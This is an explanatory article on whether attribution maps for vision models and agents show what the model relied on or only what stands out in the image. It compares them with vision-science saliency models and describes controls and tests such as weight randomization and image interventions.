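# Do attribution maps show a vision model's reasons or only what stands out in the image?

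## Attribution maps and the question of what they show

An attribution map is a heatmap that assigns each part of an image a share of the responsibility for a model's output. Researchers lay these maps over photographs to check whether a classifier has learned the right thing, and over video frames or screenshots to study agents that act on what they see. The maps are easy to make and read, but it is much harder to know whether they are right.

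Suppose a classifier labels a photo "dog", and the heatmap highlights the dog but not the lawn. The dog is also the brightest thing in the picture and the only thing in sharp focus, and it is in the middle of the frame. A procedure that marked bright, sharp or central things would have produced much the same heatmap without access to the classifier. We therefore can't tell from the heatmap alone whether it highlights the dog because the model recognized the animal by its appearance, as most people would conclude, or because the dog stands out in these ways.

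### From a model's output to a heatmap

A vision model receives an image as a grid of numbers and computes scores from it. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual classifier as a feature extractor that condenses the image, followed by a classifier head that turns the resulting features into a prediction. The head computes one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. A model that writes captions or answers questions computes a score for every word it might write next. An agent computes scores for its possible actions, or for the words it uses to write them down. An attribution map explains one such score, written $S_c(x)$ for class, word or action $c$ and image $x$.

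An attribution method divides a model's score for an image among the numbers that make up the image. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the model returns a single score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many divisions fit. Each method therefore uses its own rule to choose one.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the **gradient**, which measures how steeply the score changes when one pixel changes a little:

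$$M_i = \left| \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

For a color image, they kept the largest value across each pixel's color channels. They expected the pixels with the largest gradients to mark the object's location. They used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge, with an error rate of 46.4%.

A gradient measures only the effect of small changes to an input, so it can miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-input example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so a gradient-based attribution for the input is zero, even though the output is 1 only because the input was raised from 0.

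**Gradient times input** multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. The idea comes from linear models, where a feature's coefficient times its value is exactly what that feature adds to the total. In the flat example the product is still zero, because the gradient is zero. A pixel whose value is zero also gets an attribution of zero, however the model uses it.

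**Integrated gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with the flat stretch by starting from a reference image $x'$, usually all black, and adding up the gradients along the straight path from there to the real image:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a reference of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the reference, a property known as completeness. Completeness does not guarantee that the reference was a sensible one, and a different reference gives a different map.

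**Guided backpropagation** changes how the gradient travels back through the network. Many networks use units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. On the way back, guided backpropagation deletes the signal at a unit if the unit's input was negative on the way forward or if the returning signal is negative. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), which introduced the method, reported that it produced cleaner pictures than an earlier technique. Wang and colleagues note that the method cannot show evidence against a class because it deletes the negative signals.

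**Grad-CAM** stops before it reaches the pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each of which responds to some learned pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, $\alpha^c_k$, add the grids together and keep the positive part:

$$L^c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

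In the networks used, the result was a 14-by-14 grid, which software stretches over the image as a soft blob. The method works for any output with a gradient, including a word in a caption or the answer to a question.

**Perturbation** methods need no gradients. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus's version, in which a gray patch covers one part of the image after another while the experimenter records the probability of the correct class. Places where covering causes a large drop get a high value. Other versions blur the region or fill it with noise. These methods come closest to an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to the image or the instruction followed by a measurement of how the output changes, and they work on models whose internals are not accessible. Their weakness is that the score may fall because an altered photo,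 such as one with a gray square in it, is unlike anything the model was trained on.

**Attention weights** come from transformers, the networks behind most current models that handle both images and text. A transformer cuts the image into patches, and at each layer every patch receives a weighted mixture of information from the others, with weights that add up to one. To make a map, one takes the weights that lead from the patches to the output and overlays them on the image. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a method called rollout, which combines the weights across layers. In a classifier these weights are the same for "dog" as for "cat", because the network computes them once, before it scores the classes. They show where information could flow, but that isn't enough to establish what the score depended on.

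These methods can disagree badly on the same image and model. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows a photo of a dog behind a book, which a standard network classified as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The gradient map marked the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM marked only the book. According to the chapter, nobody can say which map is right because there is no ground truth for the explanation.

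### Two meanings of "saliency map"

Most of the papers above call their heatmaps saliency maps, but vision scientists use that name for something else. Veale, Hafed and Yoshida (2017) explain in *How is visual salience computed in the brain?* that a saliency map, in this sense, represents how conspicuous each place in a scene is, whatever makes it conspicuous. A yellow dot on a blue background scores high, and so does a still patch against a moving background. Christof Koch and Shimon Ullman proposed the idea, and Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998) turned it into a working program in *A model of saliency-based visual attention for rapid scene analysis*. The program combines image features at several scales into one map, then picks out locations in order of decreasing saliency. Programs like this, which predict where people will look in an image, are called saliency models. Veale and colleagues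 distinguish the saliency map from a priority map, which adds the viewer's goals. When someone hunts for keys on a cluttered desk, small metallic things rank higher on their priority map, while the saliency map of the desk stays the same.

The word "saliency" had its own history in neural network research. Around 1990, *Optimal Brain Damage*, by Le Cun, Denker and Solla, defined the saliency of a weight as the change in the network's error when that weight is deleted. The aim was to find weights that could be removed. The 1997 survey *Feature Saliency Measures* covers measures of how much each input matters to a network, some of them based on derivatives. So "saliency" already meant importance to a network's output by the time Simonyan and colleagues wrote of an "image-specific class saliency map". They give no reason for choosing the word, and their thirteen references include nothing on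 human visual attention. Attention researchers and neural network researchers probably both took an ordinary English word for standing out and applied it to different things, the first group to what stands out to a viewer and the second to what stands out in a calculation. When the calculation was applied to pixels, it produced a heatmap over a photograph, the same format used in attention research.

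The shared name has affected how attribution maps are evaluated. *Beyond saliency* (2017) scored them by how closely they resembled the output of a saliency algorithm run on the bare image. It treated that output as the "gold standard" on the grounds that such algorithms convey what people perceive. The resemblance was high for a photo of a parachute. It was low for a photo of a rabbit, and the paper's explanation was that the cluttered scene made the saliency algorithm's output messy. It counted both photos as support for the view that the network treats images much as human vision does. But an attribution method that ignored the network and copied the conspicuous parts of the image would also score high on this test.

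From here on, "saliency" has only its vision-science sense. "Stimulus-driven saliency" means how strongly a place stands out through contrast, color, orientation or motion, regardless of the viewer's task. Heatmaps that explain models are called "attribution maps", even where the papers call them something else.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution map is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the extent that it looks right to a person. A good map would be both, but a map can be one without the other.

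Suppose the dog classifier learned from photos in which dogs nearly always stood on grass, and now labels almost anything on a lawn "dog". A map that highlights the dog would then be plausible but unfaithful, while a faithful map would highlight the lawn and look broken to most viewers. Someone who chose attribution methods by how sensible their maps looked would therefore reject the method that exposed the fault. Wang and colleagues cite a real classifier with this kind of fault, which told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

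Comparing an attribution map with where people look does not establish whether the map shows the model's reasons. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß et al., 2023) lists three explanations for a mismatch. The model may use unsuitable parts of the image, the attribution method may misreport which parts the model used, or the people may be wrong about which parts matter. A match is ambiguous too. People look at a bright dog in the center of an image, and if an attribution method is biased toward bright, central regions, it will highlight the same dog whichever parts the model used.

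Faithfulness is hard to measure directly because there are no known correct attributions to compare a map with. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of mixed up faults in the model, faults in the attribution method, and artifacts from altering the image, so they turned to axioms such as completeness. A map can also score well on faithfulness without having been derived from the model. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) scored maps of human attention as if they were attribution maps. For image classifiers, the human maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM. For two object detectors, which locate things in an image as well as naming them, the human maps scored high even though they were made without using the detectors. The paper suggests that the detectors may draw on the same information as people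 do.

Elisha and colleagues argue that the field has no consensus on which question an attribution map should answer. Fur texture, for example, may explain why a model predicted "husky" rather than "shih-tzu" but be irrelevant to why it predicted "dog" rather than "cat".

### The idea of an image-only control

An attribution map can be compared with an image-only control, a map computed without the model under study, much as medical trials compare a treatment with a placebo because people often get better anyway. The control can be as simple as an edge filter, which marks sharp changes in brightness, or a blurry blob in the center of the frame. The blob is a stronger control than it seems because human gaze and photographed objects both tend to lie near the middle of a picture, which is called center bias. The most demanding control is a saliency model, which predicts much of what catches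 a person's eye.

If a map made without the model does as well as an attribution map on the experimenter's chosen score, the attribution map has not yet shown anything about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the output of an edge detector with attribution maps for a well-known image classifier and found some of them strikingly similar. The edge detector even marked features that seemed relevant to the predicted class, although it had no information about that class.

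An attribution map that only ties with the control may still be correct, since the classifier may well depend on the dog. But that photo gives no way to tell a correct map from one that marks the dog by luck, so a useful test needs images where the two would differ. Selvaraju and colleagues used a photo that contains both a dog and a cat. An image-only control gives the same map for that photo whichever animal the question is about. Guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat", as a control would. Grad-CAM marked the dog for "boxer" and the cat for "tiger cat", which no map computed from the image alone could do.

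For an agent, the instruction can take the place of the class label. Suppose a web page has a large red "Buy now" button and a small gray link for canceling, and the agent has been told to cancel. The link is the task-relevant region, the part of the image whose content bears on the right action. A saliency model will highlight the button whatever the instruction is. If the attribution map moves from the button to the link when the instruction changes from buying to canceling, the map reflects something that the screenshot alone does not contain. Finding out whether the agent's click depended on the link still requires changing the link and seeing what the agent does.

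## Models of stimulus-driven saliency in vision science

Saliency models range from fixed filters to deep networks trained on recordings of human gaze. The filters respond only to contrast, while the trained networks also respond to faces, words and familiar objects. An attribution map could outscore the filters just by marking every face, so the meaning of such a comparison depends on what the saliency model responds to.

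### The Itti-Koch-Niebur model

The classic saliency model, published by Itti and colleagues in 1998, uses fixed filters to find places in an image that differ from their surroundings in brightness, color or orientation.

The program first splits a color image into channels. One channel holds intensity, the average of the red, green and blue values. Four more hold red, green, blue and yellow, and another set comes from filters that respond to edges and stripes at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°.

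Next, the program compares each spot with its surroundings. It repeatedly shrinks each channel by half until it has nine copies, the smallest of them 256 times narrower than the original. A pixel in a coarse copy holds the average of a large patch, so subtracting a coarse copy from a finer one shows how much a small spot differs from the area around it. For intensity, this center-surround difference is

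$$\mathcal{I}(c,s) = |I(c) \ominus I(s)|$$

where $c$ is the scale of the center (2, 3 or 4), $s$ is the scale of the surround ($c+3$ or $c+4$), and $\ominus$ means enlarging the coarse copy to the size of the finer one and subtracting point by point. A lamp on a dark wall gives a large difference, and a patch of clear sky gives almost none. The six combinations of scales yield 6 maps for intensity, 12 for color (red against green and blue against yellow) and 24 for orientation.

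The program normalizes each of these 42 maps before adding them, because a plain sum would hide an object that stands out strongly in only a few. It stretches each map to a fixed range with maximum $M$, finds the average height $\bar{m}$ of all the other local peaks, and multiplies the whole map by $(M - \bar{m})^2$. If $M$ is 10, the multiplier is 64 when the other peaks average 2, but only 1 when they average 9. A single red berry among green leaves therefore stays prominent in the color maps, while the orientation maps, which have similar peaks at hundreds of leaf edges, add little to the sum.

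Finally, the program adds up the maps for intensity, color and orientation separately, normalizes the three sums $\bar{\mathcal{I}}$, $\bar{\mathcal{C}}$ and $\bar{\mathcal{O}}$ in the same way (written $\mathcal{N}$), and averages them:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathcal{N}(\bar{\mathcal{I}}) + \mathcal{N}(\bar{\mathcal{C}}) + \mathcal{N}(\bar{\mathcal{O}})\big)$$

For a photo of 640 by 480 pixels, $S$ is a grid of 40 by 30. The full model then simulates shifts of attention from one peak in $S$ to the next, but the map alone is enough for a control.

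The model reproduces a well-known pattern in human visual search. When one bar in a display differed from all the others only in color or only in orientation, the model selected it first, however many other bars there were. When the target was the only red horizontal bar among red vertical and green horizontal ones, the search took longer with every bar added.

Normalization also lets the model do more than detect edges. Itti and colleagues compared its maps with a measure of how much fine detail each patch contained. The two agreed on most images, but areas of speckle noise scored high on detail and low on saliency because they looked the same throughout. On a photo of a brick wall with one window, an edge filter would mark every brick, while the Itti-Koch-Niebur model should favor the window.

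### Graph-based visual saliency and spectral residual

Graph-based visual saliency, or GBVS, replaces the subtraction of scales with a random walk. Harel, Koch and Perona, in *Graph-Based Visual Saliency*, start from similar maps of orientation, contrast and brightness. In each map $M$, they link every location to every other and give the link a weight:

$$w\big((i,j),(p,q)\big) = \left|\log\frac{M(i,j)}{M(p,q)}\right| \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{(i-p)^2 + (j-q)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

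Each link's weight has two factors, one that is large when the two locations differ and one that is large when they are close together. A random walker moves between locations, choosing each step with a probability proportional to the link's weight. In the long run, the walker spends the most time at locations unlike their neighborhood, and the share of time spent at each location becomes its value. A second random walk, in which the walker is more likely to step to locations with high values, concentrates the result into a few peaks. The algorithm then adds up the maps.

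Harel and colleagues tested GBVS on 749 versions of 108 nature photos for which they had eye-tracking data. They scored each map by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a point where someone looked has a higher value on the map than a point where nobody looked. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect map gives 1. GBVS reached 98% of the AUC of a map made from other people's fixations, compared with 84% for the older algorithms of Itti and Koch. Despite the 84%, the older algorithms did barely better than guessing, with a median AUC of about 0.55 on these photos.

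Much of the advantage came from GBVS's preference for the center of the image, a side effect of its geometry. A location in the middle has more close neighbors than one near the edge, so the walker passes through it more often, even in a blank image. When Harel and colleagues multiplied the older algorithms' maps by the same center preference, it closed between 20% and 90% of the gap, with the 90% for the normalization method in the 1998 model. They attribute the rest to differences in how the methods handle large objects. Center-surround subtraction responds mostly near an object's borders, whereas GBVS also highlights its interior.

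Spectral residual, which Hou and Zhang published in 2007, takes a different approach and needs only a few lines of code. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). According to the web page *Spectral Residual*, the idea was to look for a property that backgrounds share, since objects have no common one, and then to remove it. The program shrinks the image to 64 by 64 gray pixels and computes the amplitudes $A$ and phases $P$. From the logarithm of the amplitudes it subtracts a local average, leaving the part that departs from the smooth trend. It then turns the waves back into an image, squares it and blurs it:

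$$R = \log A - h * \log A, \qquad S = g * \left|\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big[e^{R + iP}\big]\right|^2$$

Here $h$ is a 3-by-3 averaging filter and $g$ is a small blur. The map highlights whatever interrupts the overall texture of the image, such as a boat on open water. It misses items that differ from those around them only in subtler aspects of shape, such as a closed ring among open ones. The web page describes this as a strength because early human vision is thought to miss them too.

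The subtraction may matter less than the name "spectral residual" suggests. Li, Levine and colleagues found in *Saliency Detection* that replacing the log amplitudes with white noise gives nearly the same map. If so, the map depends mostly on the phases, which encode the positions of edges, and spectral residual is closer to an edge filter than to a model of what is unusual in a scene.

### Models trained on human gaze

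People often ignore the most conspicuous thing in a photo. In one scene from *Learning to Predict Where Humans Look*, a low-level model marked bright spots of light, while viewers looked at a person. In another, it marked a building's windows and edges, while viewers looked at the text. Judd, Ehinger and colleagues recorded where 15 people looked as they freely viewed 1,003 photos for three seconds each. About 10% of fixations (points where the eyes came to rest) landed on faces and 11% on text.

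Judd and colleagues used these recordings to train a model. For each pixel they computed the Itti-Koch channels, other color and texture features, the output of detectors for faces, people, cars and the horizon, and the distance to the center. A linear classifier learned to weight these features to separate places where people looked from places they ignored. The fifth of the image that the model ranked highest contained 75% of the fixations, compared with 85% for the top fifth of a map made from human gaze.

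Later models replaced the hand-picked features with deep networks. In *SalGAN*, Pan, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues (2017) started with VGG-16, a network trained to classify objects, and added a second half that turns its features into a saliency map. They trained the combined network on SALICON, 20,000 images with people's mouse clicks recorded as a substitute for gaze. They also trained a separate network to distinguish the predicted maps from the human ones, and trained SalGAN to produce maps that this network would classify as human.

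*DeepGaze II* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2016) took features from VGG-19, an object-recognition network that is a deeper relative of VGG-16, and trained only a small "readout" network on top of them. The readout processes each location separately, so it can weight and combine the features there but can't learn new spatial patterns. The model then blurs the readout's output, adds a preference for the center of the image and converts the output into a probability for each pixel.

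All of these models are task-independent, meaning they give one map per image whatever the viewer is trying to do, but they can still depend on more than low-level features. *What Catches the Eye* (He, Borji and colleagues, 2018) examined individual units inside SalGAN and several other deep saliency models. It found that most of the units whose activity best matched human fixations responded to one kind of object or part, such as a head or a face.

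This makes deep saliency models powerful controls, but it also makes a match with them harder to interpret. If an attribution map for a face classifier matches DeepGaze II, the map may only be highlighting what attracts the eye, or both networks may have detected the face. A match is even harder to interpret when the model under study is itself a VGG network. Pan and colleagues kept the early layers of VGG-16 fixed in SalGAN, so an experimenter who used SalGAN as a control for the standard VGG-16 classifier would be comparing two maps built partly on the same layers.

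### How much of gaze low-level contrast explains

Kümmerer, Wallis and colleagues built the Intensity Contrast Feature model (ICF) to separate the contribution of contrast from that of objects (*Understanding Low- and High-Level Contributions to Fixation Prediction*, 2017). ICF uses the same readout, blur and center preference as DeepGaze II, but replaces the VGG-19 features with 30 simple maps of the local average and local contrast of one brightness channel and two color channels at five scales. It has no filters for orientation. Any difference between the two models' predictions therefore comes from the features.

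The comparison used Judd's photos and a measure called information gain, which is how much better a model predicts each fixation than the center preference alone does:

$$IG = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\log_2 \hat{p}(x_i, y_i \mid I_i) - \log_2 p_{\text{center}}(x_i, y_i)\Big]$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the probability that the model assigns to the place $(x_i, y_i)$ where someone looked in image $I_i$. The upper reference predicts each person's fixations from everyone else's and gains 1.22 bits per fixation.

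| Prediction | Share of the 1.22 bits | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Center preference alone | 0% | 79.6% |
| Raw pixel colors | 10.7% | 81.2% |
| Itti-Koch | 18.6% | 82.3% |
| ICF | 37.2% | 84.4% |
| DeepGaze II | 80.3% | 88.3% |
| Other viewers' fixations | 100% | 89.9% |

The 2016 paper reported a higher share for DeepGaze II, about 87%. By either estimate, DeepGaze II explains more than twice as much as ICF, which explains twice as much as Itti-Koch.

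ICF still predicted fixations better than DeepGaze II on 94 of the 1,003 photos, and it explained about 25% of all fixations better than either DeepGaze II or the center preference. In a photo of a padlock on an open book, DeepGaze II predicted that people would look at the print, but they looked at the padlock, a high-contrast patch. ICF also did better on clouds and motion blur, where there are no objects to find. DeepGaze II did better where faces and words drew fixations. ICF gave high values to any skin against a dark background, on faces and hands alike, while people looked at the face.

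Kümmerer and colleagues conclude that DeepGaze II may give too little weight to contrast. Used as a control, the best predictor of gaze can therefore miss the low-level conspicuousness that an attribution map might reflect. An attribution map that marked the padlock because of its contrast would beat DeepGaze II on that photo, and only a comparison with ICF or a similar model would show why.

### Center bias

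The center preference in the table uses no information from the image, yet its AUC is 79.6%, not far below DeepGaze II's 88.3%. In Judd's recordings, 40% of fixations fell within the central 11% of the image and 70% within the central 25%. A blob at the center of the image predicted gaze as well as Judd's trained model did without its distance-to-center feature.

The center bias comes partly from photographers, who put what interests them in the middle of the picture, so viewers looking for the interesting thing look there. Jia and Bruce (2020), in *Revisiting Saliency Metrics*, consider this the main reason, and also list viewing strategy, the starting position of the eyes and a bias in the eye muscles' movements. Judd and colleagues mention that viewers sit directly in front of the screen. The bias remained strong even after they discarded each viewer's first fixation, which tends to be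 central. Photographers' choices can't fully explain the bias, because a center preference also improved the predictions for Harel's photos of foliage, which had no central subject.

People also tend to look at the centers of objects. Borji and Tanner (2015), in *Reconciling saliency and object center-bias hypotheses in explaining free-viewing fixations*, traced the outlines of objects in 60 images and measured where 17 viewers looked within them. Fixations steadily decreased from the middle of an object to its boundary. Low-level saliency decreased in the same way and could have been the cause, but a model that combined saliency with a preference for object centers predicted gaze better than either alone. A soft blob over the middle of an object, which Grad-CAM often produces, will therefore resemble human gaze even if the vision model relied on the object's outline.

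The shuffled AUC removes center bias from the score by comparing the places where people looked in one photo with places where they looked in other photos. Both sets cluster in the middle, so a central blob scores 50%, which is chance. In Kümmerer and colleagues' comparison, DeepGaze II still reached 77.7%. But Jia and Bruce point out that the shuffled score can favor maps that mark the periphery, because most of the places it counts as wrong are near the center. Judd and colleagues instead scored the central and outer parts of the images separately, and the model based only on distance to the center fell to chance in both.

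### Whether early saliency guides human vision

The saliency map began as a theory about the brain. In Koch and Ullman's version, the visual system first computes how conspicuous each part of the scene is, then selects the most conspicuous part and passes it on for recognition. This would explain how people can identify things quickly without analyzing the whole scene.

Tsotsos, Kotseruba and Wloka (2019) tested that explanation in *Rapid visual categorization is not guided by early salience-based selection*, using images from the experiments that had made rapid recognition well known. In one of these experiments, people saw a photo for 20 milliseconds and judged with 94% accuracy whether it contained an animal. They had no time to move their eyes and probably none to inspect a second location, so a saliency map would have had to rank the animal's location first.

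Tsotsos and colleagues ran eight algorithms, including Itti-Koch and DeepGaze II, and checked whether the highest point on each map fell on the target. On the most generous measure, several came close to human accuracy. When the point also had to lie within 2.5 degrees of the viewer's gaze, where vision is fairly sharp, none came close on the animal photos. A control that always chose the center of the image did almost as well as the best algorithms and sometimes beat them all. A correction in December 2019 replaced three of the paper's figures, including the one that plots these scores.

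They then blanked out everything beyond those 2.5 degrees and showed the photos to people again. Accuracy fell only from 93% to 85%. It depended on how much of the animal lay near the center, where viewers were already looking, so an early selection could add little.

One weakness of the comparison is that viewers knew they were looking for an animal and the algorithms did not. Tsotsos and colleagues estimate that such knowledge adds about ten percentage points to accuracy. After adjusting for this, DeepGaze II and another deep model exceed human accuracy on at least one measure. Tsotsos and colleagues doubt that either model resembles an early stage of vision, because both need at least 16 layers of computation and the brain has time for only about 15 before it recognizes the animal. That argument relies on a rough estimate of 10 milliseconds per layer. The paper's conclusion also applies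 only to fast categorization with a fixed gaze, and Tsotsos and colleagues accept that saliency plays a part in eye movements.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether recognition has to wait for attention to select a place. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* describes studies in which people categorized photos of animals, vehicles or faces at the edge of their vision while a difficult letter task held their attention at the center, which is hard to explain if recognition has to wait. By contrast, Töllner, Zehetleitner and colleagues (2011) found in *Stimulus Saliency Modulates Pre-Attentive Processing Speed in Human Visual Cortex* that people responded faster to targets that differed more from their surroundings in color or orientation, and that an electrical brain signal linked to shifts of attention also came earlier.

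Timing may explain why some of these results differ. *On the Importance of Relative Salience* describes an experiment by Donk and van Zoest in which people had to move their eyes to the more conspicuous of two tilted lines. Eye movements made within about 250 milliseconds of the display's appearance usually went to the correct line, while later ones were no better than chance. Saliency therefore seems to influence early eye movements but not later ones. Judd's viewers saw each photo for three seconds, so most of their fixations came after the first 250 milliseconds. This may be one reason why models trained on such data depend so heavily on faces and text.

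This further weakens the argument in *Beyond saliency* that a network treats images much as human vision does if its attribution maps resemble a saliency algorithm's output. Saliency models can still serve as controls, because a control needn't work the way the brain does.

### The controls from weakest to strongest

We can rank the controls by how much they capture about an image. Outscoring each one rules out a different uninteresting explanation for an attribution map's success.

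| Control | What it marks | Explanation ruled out by outscoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Random map | Arbitrary places | The map scored well by luck |
| Center blob | The middle of the frame | The map scored well only because the objects were central |
| Edge filter | Every sharp change in brightness | The map only traces outlines and texture |
| Itti-Koch | Places that differ from their surroundings in brightness, color or orientation | The map only marks conspicuous spots |
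| GBVS | Regions unlike their neighborhood, with extra weight in the middle | The map only combines conspicuousness with a central position |
| Fixation-trained model | What people look at without a task, including faces and text | The map only marks what attracts people whatever the task |

The controls are ordered by what they contain, and their scores may not follow that order. The center blob ignores the image's content, but on ordinary photos it can beat Itti-Koch, and it beat more advanced algorithms in some of Tsotsos and colleagues' tests. An attribution map that outscores a fixation-trained model could also lose to the blob on a set of photos with central subjects, so the simpler controls are worth running even when a stronger one is available. ICF is a useful addition between GBVS and the fixation-trained deep networks because it learned from human gaze but has no features for recognizing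 objects.

The attention maps of DINO, a transformer trained on images without labels or gaze data, resemble human gaze and could be harder for attribution maps to beat than any control in the table. In *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) used DINO's maps to reveal an image a few patches at a time, starting with the patch that received the most attention, and measured how well DINO's features supported classification at each step. The maps identified informative regions better than established models of human gaze did. This comparison favored DINO because the same network chose and processed the regions, which may be useful mainly for classification with DINO's features. The paper also cites evidence that DINO's attention picks out the odd item in artificial displays, which deep saliency models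 fail to do. An experimenter studying another classifier can therefore use DINO's attention map as an image-only control that responds to both meaningful objects and simple oddity.

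## How an attribution map is tested against an image-only control

An attribution map can closely match an image-only control for at least three reasons. Suppose an agent is told to buy an item and clicks a large red "Buy now" button. The attribution map and a saliency model both highlight the button.

When an agent clicks a button on a shopping page, the attribution map for that click may overlap with an image-only map for any of three reasons. The attribution method may mark high-contrast places regardless of what the agent's network computes, so the map contains no information about the click. Or the agent may rely on whatever stands out and would click the brightest button on any page, in which case the map is accurate but the agent is faulty. Or the agent may have read the label, which is on a conspicuous button because shops want people to buy, and both the map and the agent are fine.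 The overlap could be identical in all three cases, so an experimenter can't distinguish them by a similarity score and has to change something and see what happens to the map or the agent's behavior.

### Tests that separate the three explanations

| Test | The method copies the image | The model relies on whatever stands out | The relevant object happens to stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the learned weights with random ones | The map stays much the same | The map changes | The map changes |
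| Ask about a different object in the same image | The map stays the same | The map stays the same, and the answer is often wrong | The map moves to the new object |
| Alter a conspicuous irrelevant region, then a dull relevant one | The effects need not follow the map | The conspicuous region has the larger effect | The relevant region has the larger effect |

These are pure cases, and real ones can be mixtures.

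Randomizing a network's weights mainly tests whether an attribution map copies the image. Randomization erases what the network learned, so a map that looks the same afterward can't show what the network learned. But an untrained network may still respond to contrast. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made maps of game-playing networks by blurring one spot at a time and measuring the change inside the network. Even before training, the maps had a correlation of 0.17 with a model of human players' gaze. A map that marks bright objects may be accurate for such a network, so a map that survives randomization does not always mean the attribution method is at fault.

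An experimenter can also change what the network learns instead of destroying it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photos. In the first, a translucent logo lay over 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it lay over half of each, so it did not predict the animal. The third had no logo. Networks trained on the first version used the logo, since their AUC for telling the animals apart fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photos where the logo no longer predicted the animal.

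A faithful attribution map should therefore have given the logo more importance for these networks than for the others. All five attribution methods gave the logo's area about twice the image's average importance, whichever version the network had learned from. The presence of the logo in the test photo explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in that figure, while whether the logo was informative in training explained at most 3%. For an edge filter, the logo's presence explained 39%.

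Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how the test image looks. Some of the importance the maps assign to the logo may still be real. The AUC of networks trained without the logo fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when it appeared mostly on dogs, so the logo probably affected their outputs too. Measuring how much the logo changed each network's score on each photo would show how much of the attribution was justified.

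They also recoded the photos so that dark pixels had high numbers instead of low ones. The networks classified as well as before, but three of the five methods, including integrated gradients, now mostly gave the bright logo less importance than the same area without the logo, so their maps had partly followed the raw pixel values. The other two methods still highlighted the logo, as an edge filter would. The unprocessed image is therefore a useful control alongside the edge filter.

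An image-only control stays the same when the question changes. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has a good pair of questions for this test, though it uses them to study a model's internal representations: "What object is left of the blue square?" and "What object is right of the blue square?" They differ in one word and both mention the blue square, so a map that moves from one neighbor to the other depends on what the question asks about. If the map stays the same, the model's answers help explain why. A model that relies only on the most conspicuous object should get one of the questions wrong. If it gets both right, the map probably leaves out something the model used.

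The experimenter also needs to know how much a map changes for trivial reasons. *VisionQ* (2026) tests models that compare the outputs of computer vision methods by a named criterion. It changes the criterion while keeping the images, then compares the effect on the map with the effect of rewording the same question, which should be small, and of using a different image, which should be large. For one model, the attention maps under the new criterion still overlapped the original ones by 67% to 71%. About a tenth of the image patches received most of the attention, so the maps did not overlap merely because both covered nearly the whole image.

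The model's weights must also stay the same. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) compared the attention maps of captioning models on two tasks, describing a photo and saying what a person in it was paying attention to. They trained the models further before the second task, so a difference between the two maps may come from the training rather than the task.

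**Intervening on the image** is the only one of these tests that measures what the output depends on. Removing the whole image is a good first step because a model can sometimes answer from the question alone. *AnswerMap* (2026) deleted the image to find out which correctly answered questions had needed it. The height of a map's peak predicted this no better than chance (AUC 0.49). A map can therefore peak sharply on the object in question even when the model did not need the image to answer.

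The next step is to alter matched pairs of regions. The two regions in each pair should have the same size, similar contrast and a similar distance from the center, but only one should be relevant to the task. If altering the relevant region changes the output more, the difference can't be due to how much that region stands out. A second set of pairs, in which both regions are irrelevant but differ in contrast, shows whether altering the region that stands out more has a larger effect on the output.

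### What the comparison measures reward

Most experimenters score how similar two maps are with measures from research on human gaze. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023), for example, used measures designed for saliency models to compare the attribution maps of two kinds of network. Below, $M$ is the attribution map and $R$ is the reference, which can be a saliency map, a fixation map or a map of measured effects.

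**Pearson correlation** compares the values of the two maps place by place:

$$r(M,R) = \frac{\sum_i (M_i - \bar M)(R_i - \bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (M_i - \bar M)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}}$$

The measure gives higher scores to maps that are high and low in the same places and by proportionate amounts. It penalizes marking a wrong place as much as missing a right one.

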